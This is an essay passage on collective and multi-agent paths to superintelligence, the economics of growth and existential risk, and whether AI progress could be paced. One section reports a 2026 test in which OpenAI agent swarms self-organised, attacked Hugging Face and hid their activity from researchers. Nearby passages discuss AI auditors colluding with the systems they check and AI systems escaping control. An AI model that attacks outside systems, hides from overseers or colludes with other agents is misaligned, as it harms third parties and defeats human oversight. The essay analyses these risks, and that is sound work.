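Readers who want a forecast often find posthumanist writing frustrating. When the National Humanities Center's *Contemplating Singularity* (2009) appeared online, a reader named Bill Benzon called it "something of a bait-and-switch". He complained that it seemed to be about whether intelligent machines would eclipse people, but then set that question aside. Dale Carrico, a critic of futurism, thinks the confusion comes from using one word for both speculation about future technology and criticism of humanism.

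Hayles does make some predictions. She told Damiani that *How We Became Posthuman* was mainly an attempt to say what the posthuman "is turning out to be". She also said that human evolution will from now on be inseparable from the development of AI. This last prediction is too general to test, because it would be true whether people prospered alongside AI or lost control of it.

Hayles's hope for a partnership between people and machines is easier to test if it means that the two do better together than either does alone. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people created something, such as a text or an image, and to hurt when they made decisions. Partnership therefore doesn't guarantee that people will remain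 useful as machines improve. Hayles could reply that she values it for other reasons, but that would make her hope a value judgment rather than a prediction.

Posthumanists have more to contribute on what plenty should include. The economists and engineers in earlier sections mostly counted income, energy or floor space per person. If other species also have a claim to enough land, water and food, there might still be scarcity even if every human lived like a Dane. The smaller basket of decent-living goods would leave more for other species, so posthumanists have a reason to prefer sufficiency to fivefold growth, even if both would end human poverty.

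## Could greater intelligence come from many minds instead of one?

Posthumanists object to the picture of a single mind overtaking humanity, but few of them forecast what will happen instead. Several scientists have tried, and they expect intelligence to grow as a city does, through more members and richer connections between them, with people still part of it. In such a future, no machine would raise itself above everyone else by its own efforts. Change could still be very fast, and people might not control it.

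### Heylighen's global brain

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen defines the global brain as the intelligent network of the world's people and the technologies that connect them and store their knowledge. The idea has a long history. Herbert Spencer compared society to a living organism in the nineteenth century, H. G. Wells wanted a universal store of knowledge, and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected humanity to evolve into a higher level of mind.

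Heylighen used the idea to answer Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he objected that the argument treats intelligence as something that can grow inside a closed system, like a brain kept alive in a tank. In his view, intelligence depends on a rich and constant exchange with the world, in which people and animals act, notice what happens and adjust. A mind without that exchange could not set off an intelligence explosion alone. He concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies.

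Games are an exception. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better than any person at chess and Go by playing against itself. It could learn in isolation because the rules of a game determine the result of every move, but nobody has such rules for medicine or chip manufacturing.

Heylighen's argument is also weaker against machines that are connected to the world. Current AI agents learn from human writing, search the internet and run experiments, and Good's argument does not assume a machine cut off from the world. But needing to interact with the world could still slow progress. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed must wait for their experiments to finish. This supports Ord's doubt that generation times could approach zero.

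In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) expects the global brain to tackle every challenge facing humanity as a whole. He thinks it could, within a few decades, develop practical versions of four qualities people usually attribute to God: knowing everything, being everywhere, being able to do anything and wishing everyone well. Universal goodwill is harder to explain than universal knowledge, because the people and companies in the network quarrel with each other. Heylighen accepts that there are many dangers along the way but calls his scenario fundamentally optimistic.

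The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) agrees that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain, but she is more worried about it. AI services from different companies might form a larger system that nobody designed or can inspect, and the usual methods of making a model safe might not work on it. She calls this the "AI Megasystem Control Problem". Dividing AI into many limited services, as Drexler proposed, would not remove this danger.

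### A world of views

Veitas and Weinbaum, who prefer the term "intelligence expansion" to "explosion", described how the members of such a network might live together. Their future society includes people, machines, organisations and perhaps augmented apes or dolphins. Each member has a worldview, a set of beliefs, values and ways of acting. Veitas and Weinbaum want these worldviews to be modular, so that a member can replace one belief or method and keep the rest, and open, so that members can deal with others who disagree. Temporary coalitions would form around shared interests, as open-source software projects do, and take over much of the work of nation states.

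They recommend this variety partly as protection. Technology now changes the world faster than people can understand it, and decisions based on outdated ideas make society less stable. Trying to shield every weak point can make matters worse. They compare this to a person who keeps guarding a healed injury and therefore loses range of movement and becomes easier to hurt.

They also expect abundance to make variety easier, because members who no longer have to compete for the means to survive can choose what to join out of interest. This argument assumes there is plenty for everyone but doesn't include a way to share it. Members could still fight over compute and good land. A temporary coalition that anyone can leave would also struggle to collect the taxes that a basic income requires.

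### Were earlier leaps in intelligence social?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of one titanic mind raising itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". All three belong to a research team at Google, and they published the essay in *Science*. They base this view largely on history, arguing that each earlier leap in intelligence created a new kind of group instead of a better individual brain.

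Evans and colleagues begin with primates, whose intelligence increased with the size of their social groups and not with the difficulty of their habitats. Language then let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate for longer than any of them lived. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they fitted into the wider economy, but the system he worked in could do more than he could. Evans and colleagues see large language models as the next step in this sequence because the models learn from what people have written.

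They expect that step to involve billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents. One person might direct many agents and also share an AI with many other people. An agent with a difficult problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Each copy could do the same with its own part.

Evans and colleagues reject the idea of a single mind raising its own intelligence, but not the idea of a great rise in intelligence. They call the earlier leaps "intelligence explosions" too, and say the next one has in a sense already begun. They disagree with Good mainly about what would become more intelligent. The economist Glen Weyl, whose work they cite, uses "superintelligence" just as broadly. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he thinks it has existed in collective form for thousands of years. The arrival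 of superintelligence sounds much less alarming on that definition, but we can't infer from it how fast the next collective will develop.

The historical argument has two weaknesses. First, the theory that primate intelligence grew with group size also holds that primates in larger groups had larger brains, so the first leap involved better brains as well as new groups. Second, the later leaps may have relied on culture and cooperation because human brains evolve slowly and nobody could build better ones. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems differ in this respect, since developers or the systems themselves can quickly change their code and design.

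The network scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans and his colleagues, responded to the essay in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). He complained that leading scientific journals tend to promote the AI industry's narrative, including the story that groups of agents are about to become superintelligent. The essay's connection with Google is a good reason to look closely at the evidence, though it does not make the argument wrong.

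### Debate inside a reasoning model

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped to write, provides the main experimental evidence. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary models. They then used another AI to search the working for four signs of conversation: answering one's own question, moving to a different viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them.

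DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained questions and answers more often than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. The difference was about 35 percentage points on the same problems, after the researchers adjusted for the length of the reasoning. Changes of viewpoint were 21 points more common. On one chemistry problem, R1's reasoning included objections to its earlier steps, while V3's continued without correction to a wrong answer.

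The researchers also tested whether the conversation causes better answers, which this comparison can't show. In a smaller model derived from R1, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They changed the strength of this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 puzzles from the Countdown game, in which a player combines several numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. Strengthening the pattern doubled the model's accuracy, while suppressing it lowered accuracy slightly, to 23.8 per cent.

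In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format. Its reasoning still came to include more questions and more conflicts between viewpoints. They also had small models imitate either conversations between several characters or reasoning in a single voice, and then trained both groups on Countdown.

| Intervention | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
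|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the surprise pattern | 27.1% | 54.8% |
| Imitating conversations instead of one voice (Qwen model, after 40 training steps) | 28% | 38% |
| Imitating conversations instead of one voice (Llama model, after 150 training steps) | 18% | 40% |

These effects are large, but conversation may not explain all of them. The researchers had chosen the surprise pattern from many candidates. When they picked a conversational pattern at random, strengthening it raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Surprise may have a larger effect because it often comes just before somebody notices a mistake, and the model checked its work much more often when the pattern was stronger. A Qwen model that had imitated no conversations eventually caught up, so practice in conversation may mainly have sped up training. Kim and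 colleagues acknowledge that their training experiments used small models and simple tasks.

The evidence for several distinct "voices" is weaker still, because it relies on another AI's judgement. The researchers tested this judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it estimated the number of speakers well. But those debates did have several speakers, and an AI asked to find different voices in one model's working might find them even if there is only one. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the working is a real discussion or one mind's imitation of one.

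### From one model to a society

If the results hold for large models and harder problems, they would support the claim that disagreement improves reasoning, but a society needs more than disagreement. All the voices in a model share the same knowledge and training, and the model gets one reward for the right answer. People in a society know and want different things, and some have reasons to lie.

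AI companies' experience also suggests that a model can produce good debates on its own and still work badly with others. In Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said that earlier reasoning models had been trained to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their work. OpenAI later trained models to cooperate, which he called "a very difficult thing to train".

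Kim's experiment could even count against the plural view. If one model can produce a useful debate by itself, its owner could get some of the benefits of a society without involving other AIs or people.

### Do more agents add intelligence or only speed?

A swarm is a group of AI agents working toward a shared goal. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam argues that adding agents to a swarm mostly helps it solve problems sooner and does much less to help it solve harder ones. This continues his earlier argument that AI research faces diminishing returns. Some models of an intelligence explosion assume that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research, and one that Naam cites assumes that it makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. He thinks the best evidence on large teams of agents points to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic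 returns, each doubling of the number of agents adds the same amount of output.

Suppose a company has enough compute to run about a thousand agents. To run a million on the same compute, it must make its software a thousand times as efficient, which takes about ten doublings. If each doubling requires 20 per cent more research than the last, then after ten doublings the next would require about 6.2 times as much research as the first (1.2¹⁰).

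Under logarithmic returns, one agent might produce one unit of research a day, and each doubling of the swarm would add one more. A thousand agents would produce 11 units and a million would produce 21. Output would not quite double while the difficulty rose sixfold, so each further doubling of efficiency would take more than three times as long as at the start.

Ord's estimate for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model leads to the opposite result. He puts λ, the measure of how well researchers work in parallel, between 0.5 and 0.7, similar to estimates for human teams. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many agents produce about 64 times as much research, and each doubling of efficiency takes about a tenth of the original time.

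There are too few tests to show which assumption is better. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5.5 model improved most when it went from one agent to ten, with much smaller gains after that. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty within a two-hour limit, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. This supports Naam's view that swarms mainly add speed. However, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams beat single agents on certain tests even when the single agent had plenty of time, and that only the team finished one of the tasks.

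The most famous success of a swarm is hard to interpret. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, the Millennium Prize problem Patel had in mind. Brown said that a thousand agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive. He gave most of the credit to the underlying model and said he "wouldn't even attribute 10%" to the use of many agents.

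Understanding AI points out that even swarms that only add speed could help produce a more intelligent model sooner, and so contribute to an intelligence explosion. Brown thinks a hundredfold speed-up of AI research is unlikely soon but does not rule out a threefold one. Naam replies that progress may depend on new concepts, which large numbers of similar agents seem poor at finding. He admits he has less data than he would like and that the returns could improve.

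### Can a society of machines improve itself?

Genewein and colleagues treat groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The other routes are larger models, new kinds of AI and recursive self-improvement. Developers could follow all four at once, and progress on one could speed up the others. On this view, a future with many minds may lead to an intelligence explosion rather than being an alternative to it.

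Groups of AI agents could have advantages that human organisations lack. Copies of one model can exchange information very quickly, so an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of management. Agents might also gain from specialising. Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. When agents specialise, the group needs fewer resources for the same work and might use the savings to run more agents, which would allow further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues call this process cooperative self-improvement. It resembles Good's feedback loop, except that the whole group improves instead of one machine.

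Most specialists in today's AI swarms are the same general model with different instructions, and the gains usually come from doing many things at once. Human teams also benefit from members who know different things. Nobody has yet established how much a group of near-identical agents can gain in that way.

The process also does not require people. Evans and colleagues say that humans will stay involved, but this is more a proposal than a prediction. They want AI to work within institutions that define roles, such as judge, attorney and jury in a court, and they stress that a court works whoever fills those roles. If so, a machine could replace the person in any role if it did the job well enough.

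### Many agents acting against people's wishes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, another AI developer. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board, and hundreds took part in the attack. They formed teams without being told to and divided up the work. According to CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, they also hid their activity from human researchers. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told CBS News that OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards for the test, so the incident is weaker evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use. It still shows that a system can escape human control without one dominant mind.

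Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* separates three questions about "many minds": how many agents make the important decisions, how many people give them instructions, and how many companies built them. The Hugging Face swarm had several leaders, and which agents led depended largely on what information each had found. But all the agents came from one company and arguably worked for one user, so they did not represent different interests. Krueger compared such a swarm to a colony of bees, which he said might be better seen as a single mind.

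The attack strengthens the case for the institutions that Evans and colleagues propose. They say the main method of training AI to behave well resembles a parent correcting a child, and they doubt it can work for billions of agents. They would rather have AI systems check one another, as branches of government do. For example, a labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, and an AI working for the courts could check one used by the executive branch.

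Evans and colleagues also want designers to borrow from research on human teams. The management scholar Ethan Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that he too had expected agents to need people to organise them carefully, but he was wrong because they learned to organise themselves. People may therefore not need to design institutions to make swarms productive. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also well organised, and being better at dividing up work would not have given them a reason to stop.

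A system of checks works only if the agents checking are independent enough to object. An auditor that is a copy of the model it audits may miss the same faults, and companies now train agents to cooperate with one another. Even an auditor from a rival company could fail if the other agents persuaded it to share their goal.

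## Would a world without a singularity last?

Any future without a singularity could be temporary. A rich and peaceful world might destroy itself, run out of new ideas, or reach a singularity a few centuries late. Even the Golden Age that Vinge imagined ends with the species becoming "something greater". Whether such a world counts as an end state or only a delay depends on how long it lasts and what ends it.

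### Bostrom's four families of futures

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorted humanity's long-run prospects into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

Extinction means that people die out and leave no successors. Bostrom thought natural disasters were unlikely to cause this soon, because the species has survived them for tens of thousands of years. He worried more about new technology, such as engineered viruses. He cites John Leslie, who put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30 per cent, and Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom warned that such figures may be too high, since people who think the danger is great are more likely to write books about it.

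In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, as in Vinge's Wheel of Time. Bostrom doubted that this could continue indefinitely. Whatever caused the collapses would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that anticipated it, yet never kill everyone. There is no historical example of this, because past collapses were local and other societies carried on.

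On a plateau, technology levels off before it fundamentally changes human life. Bostrom uses "posthumanity" for a condition of the world in which that change has happened. Nobody's body or brain has to change, and enormously long lives or an enormous population might be enough. He described two paths to posthumanity, a singularity and a slow climb. Most routes to plenty without a singularity lead either to a plateau or to the slow climb.

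### What could hold a plateau in place?

Bostrom considered three things that might stop technology from advancing further: physical law, difficulty and choice. He knew of no physical law that would stop it. Difficulty usually only slows progress, because people can eventually complete a long series of steps if each one is feasible. It would be a permanent barrier only if further progress required machines so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. It would also have to block all of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, because any one of them might be enough to transform human life.

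One barrier could do more damage than this, as in Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, where a stall in software spreads to the fields that depend on better computers. But it is hard to believe that such a stall would hold back medicine for ten thousand years.

For technology to plateau by choice, most people would have to turn against new technology. Every country and underground group would then have to stop developing it, and their successors would have to keep to that decision for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom added that enforcing the decision, through means such as mind control or worldwide surveillance, might change human life so much that it would count as posthuman anyway.

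He concluded that a plateau is less likely to last the longer the period. If a plateau has a 1 per cent chance of ending in any century, the chance that it lasts 10,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the chance that it lasts 100,000 years is about one in 23,000.

This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every century, the risks for all future centuries would add up to only 2 per cent, and the plateau would probably last for ever. Bostrom makes the same point about recurrent collapse. He also describes how a political system might make a plateau this stable by using much more surveillance to keep everything as it is, though few people who hope for plenty without a singularity have such a system in mind.

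His argument is convincing for very long periods but has little bearing on the next few centuries. A comfortable 500-year plateau would span about twenty generations, and the people living through it would hardly think of their lives as a delay. The plateau could also end in a slow climb instead of a singularity.

Another reason Bostrom doubted that the world would level off soon was that growth showed no sign of stopping. At the pace of the previous half-century, he wrote, the world would be seven times richer by 2050. Starting from 2007, when he circulated the essay, that requires growth of about 4.6 per cent a year. At the 2.6 per cent that the World Bank expects for the 2020s, the world economy would only triple by 2050. It would still be growing, but a shrinking population could cause it to level off.

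### Fewer people, fewer ideas

A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to stay the same size. In the United Nations figures of 2019 used by Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Jones observed that families have no particular reason to settle just above two children instead of just below. For the economy, however, the difference is enormous:

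1. Income per person grows in the long run because people discover new ideas, which everyone can use at once.
2. A smaller population discovers fewer of them.
3. Ideas also become harder to find.
4. If the population keeps shrinking at a steady rate, all the research that people will ever do adds up to a finite amount.
5. Knowledge and living standards therefore level off, while the population dwindles towards zero.

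Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result. He obtained it by putting a shrinking population into his research equation, which gives:

final income ÷ present income = [1 + g ÷ (γ × η)]^(γ/λ)

Here g is the present growth rate of income per person, η is the rate at which the population shrinks, and λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. The parameter γ combines λ with the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and evidence from several industries suggests that γ is about a third. If g and η are both 1 per cent and λ is 1, final income is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times present income. If λ is ¾, it is about 1.9 times present income. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, income would level off at 2.7 times the present level.

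The table follows the case in which λ is 1.

| Years from now | Population | Annual growth of income per person | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.28% | 1.30 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.13% | 1.43 |
| 200 | 14% | 0.04% | 1.53 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1.59 |

With a constant population, growth would also slow, but income would keep rising without limit. Income would have a ceiling only if the population kept falling.

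This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on compound growth, as Keynes did. On these figures, income would never double again. Jones's result matters less for ending poverty. Poor countries can copy ideas that rich ones already use, and existing ideas are enough to give Danes their present income. Giving everyone the basket of decent-living goods requires even less new knowledge, and a smaller population would need fewer of those goods.

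Jones says his result is not a forecast. Groups that have many children may become a larger share of the population, and the move to cities could delay stagnation if people there have more ideas. Governments could also pay people to have larger families, but they might act too late. In his main calibration, even the best policy leads to stagnation once productivity growth falls below about 0.1 per cent a year, because by then there is so much knowledge per person that extra people can add little to it.

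### Could AI supply the missing researchers?

Jones mentions AI as one possible solution. In his equation, with λ at 1 and β, the measure of how fast ideas get harder to find, at 3, income in the long run grows a third as fast as research effort. Research effort must then grow by 3 per cent a year to keep income rising by 1 per cent a year. If AI could do nearly all the research, increasing the compute devoted to it by 3 per cent a year would be enough, however few people were left.

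Such growth would be steady, because an explosion requires λ to be greater than β, and on these figures β is three times λ. But the figures describe the whole economy. β may be much lower for AI software, so AI could still improve itself explosively while other industries advanced slowly.

AI also has to replace researchers almost completely for this to work. If people must still choose the questions or run the clinical trials, they will limit the pace of research, and a shrinking population would again hold back growth. So a society that wanted slow growth to last for centuries might need machines that could do its science, and would then have to make sure they did not start an explosion.

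### Does slow progress prolong the danger?

A slow route to plenty also gives a catastrophe more time to happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, studied this problem for existential catastrophes, by which they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They call the risk at any moment the hazard rate. If X is the hazard rate added up over all future time, then:

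chance of survival = e^(−X)

If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving for 1,000 years is 37 per cent, and for 10,000 years it is about one in 22,000. Humanity can have a long future only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for its total over all time to be finite. If technology stopped at a dangerous level and the danger never fell, a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Returning to an earlier level of technology would not help for long because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, a world returned to its condition in 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

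Suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and that humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage with a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts a century, the total chance of catastrophe is about 18 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts fifty years and the chance is under 10 per cent. Faster progress makes no difference if technology never becomes safe, because the cumulative hazard is then infinite at either speed.

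Growth could also lower the hazard by making people richer. Richer people lose less by giving up some consumption and have more to live for, so they should spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that risk can therefore rise and then fall, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. They compare this to pollution, which may get worse while a country industrialises and then fall once it can afford to clean up.

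The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay in a business newsletter, took this as a case against slowing down at all. But the safest rate could be well above zero and still below the present one.

### When is faster progress more dangerous?

Some dangers come from developing a technology, for example from switching on an AI whose effects nobody knows. In slides for an economics conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) call this transition risk. If doubling the speed of progress doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same, because the risky period is half as long. If it quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, the total risk doubles.

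Speed is also dangerous when safety improves on its own timetable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology makes the world riskier as it advances, while policies and safety tools reduce the risk at a pace that technology does not affect:

hazard = (1 + t)^k ÷ (1 + t)²

This formula puts the claim that institutions need time into mathematical form. The numerator is the level of technology, which rises faster when k is higher, and the denominator is the protection that policy provides. The total hazard over all future time is X = 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. The chance of survival is therefore 37 per cent if k is 0, which means that technology stands still while policy keeps improving. It falls to 14 per cent if k is ½ and to zero if k is 1 or more.

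Faster progress brings some safeguards sooner, such as vaccines and ways to detect new diseases, but treaties, elections and court cases take months or years however fast laboratories work. Nobody has measured which kind of safeguard matters more for AI, so the model can't show whether AI development should go faster.

The case for speed also requires governments to weigh safety against consumption sensibly. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, includes the objection that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons no matter how rich they are. A wealthier world would then have more to spend on such weapons as well as on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reviews similar growth models and concludes, more cautiously, that safety may deserve more attention than faster growth as societies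 get richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves also limit their conclusion to the speed of technology as a whole. It has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI or whether to slow only some kinds of AI development. A government could accept their argument, speed up work on vaccines, and still restrict AI systems that design their own successors.

Slow change has its own danger, because people may not notice it. Extra time helps institutions only if the people in them see what is happening and act on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that many small harms from AI could weaken political and economic structures until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Bostrom mentions the geographer Jared Diamond's similar idea of "creeping normalcy", in which people accept in small steps an outcome they would have fought if it had come all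 at once.

### Could people choose to avoid a singularity?

Vinge thought that governments could not prevent a singularity. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote in 1993. He expected competition to keep progress going even if every government was in deadly fear of a singularity. He also thought that safety rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competitors would prefer the more dangerous machine.

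This is a strong argument against a permanent ban, which would have to meet Bostrom's conditions and bind everyone. It is weaker against a temporary slowdown, which would have to bind only those able to compete, and only for a few years. The most advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips from a few factories, which governments can monitor more easily than ideas. But their control would weaken as software improved. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, after five years a developer could build the same system with 1/243 of the compute.

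Vinge's argument also assumes that governments would want to win the race. A government that expected to lose control of a superhuman machine would gain little by building it first. It might still continue if it thought its rivals were less worried, so a slowdown would depend on each side being able to check on the others.

Vinge himself thought people would have some influence over a singularity. "We are the initiators," he wrote, comparing it to an avalanche that a small movement can set off. People could try to start it in a less harmful way, although they might not know which action would achieve that.

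By late 2026, many people in AI were discussing whether to "pace the frontier", which means slowing or pausing AI progress through government policy and the companies' own decisions. Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion that the usual reason is to give alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, time to catch up. He is more hopeful than Vinge, and thinks people could slow AI progress if they were frightened enough, but does not believe they could stop it completely.

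Smith also doubts that a slowdown would change the outcome much, since it would add only "a few extra years". Halving the pace of AI progress would postpone an intelligence explosion due in 2032 to about 2037, and one due in 2028 to 2030. Once the explosion began, he thinks, AI would improve so fast that human alignment researchers would immediately fall behind.

### What would a few extra years be worth?

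The slowdown in Smith's dates only postpones the start of an explosion. A different rule could slow the explosion itself by making each round of improvement take longer. In the earlier example, capability more than tripled in a year because each monthly round added 10 per cent. If companies had to test each model for six months before using it to build the next, capability would rise by only 21 per cent a year. But they would have to obey the rule just when breaking it was most profitable, so Vinge's objection would fully apply.

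A simple delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't solve the alignment problem. Suppose that the arrival of superhuman AI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, that the world becomes safe if it goes well, and that nuclear war and other dangers add 0.1 percentage points of risk for each year of waiting. A five-year delay then adds about half a percentage point. The delay makes survival more likely if work done in those years cuts the risk from AI to 9 per cent, but not if the risk falls only to 9.8 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain. A full account would also include the people who died during the delay from diseases that AI might have cured, and those who stayed poor for longer.

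Five years is long enough for some useful work. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so investigators could complete more than twenty like it, one after another. Legislators could pass and revise laws on testing AI or on sharing the income from it. But reorganising whole industries around electricity took about forty years, so a similar reorganisation around AI would have barely started.

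Smith accepts that pacing might work if AI progress is steady, because alignment researchers would then have a chance to keep up. His objection is therefore strongest for people who expect an explosion. For those who expect gradual change, a slower pace could give institutions more time at each stage, though plenty would take longer to arrive.
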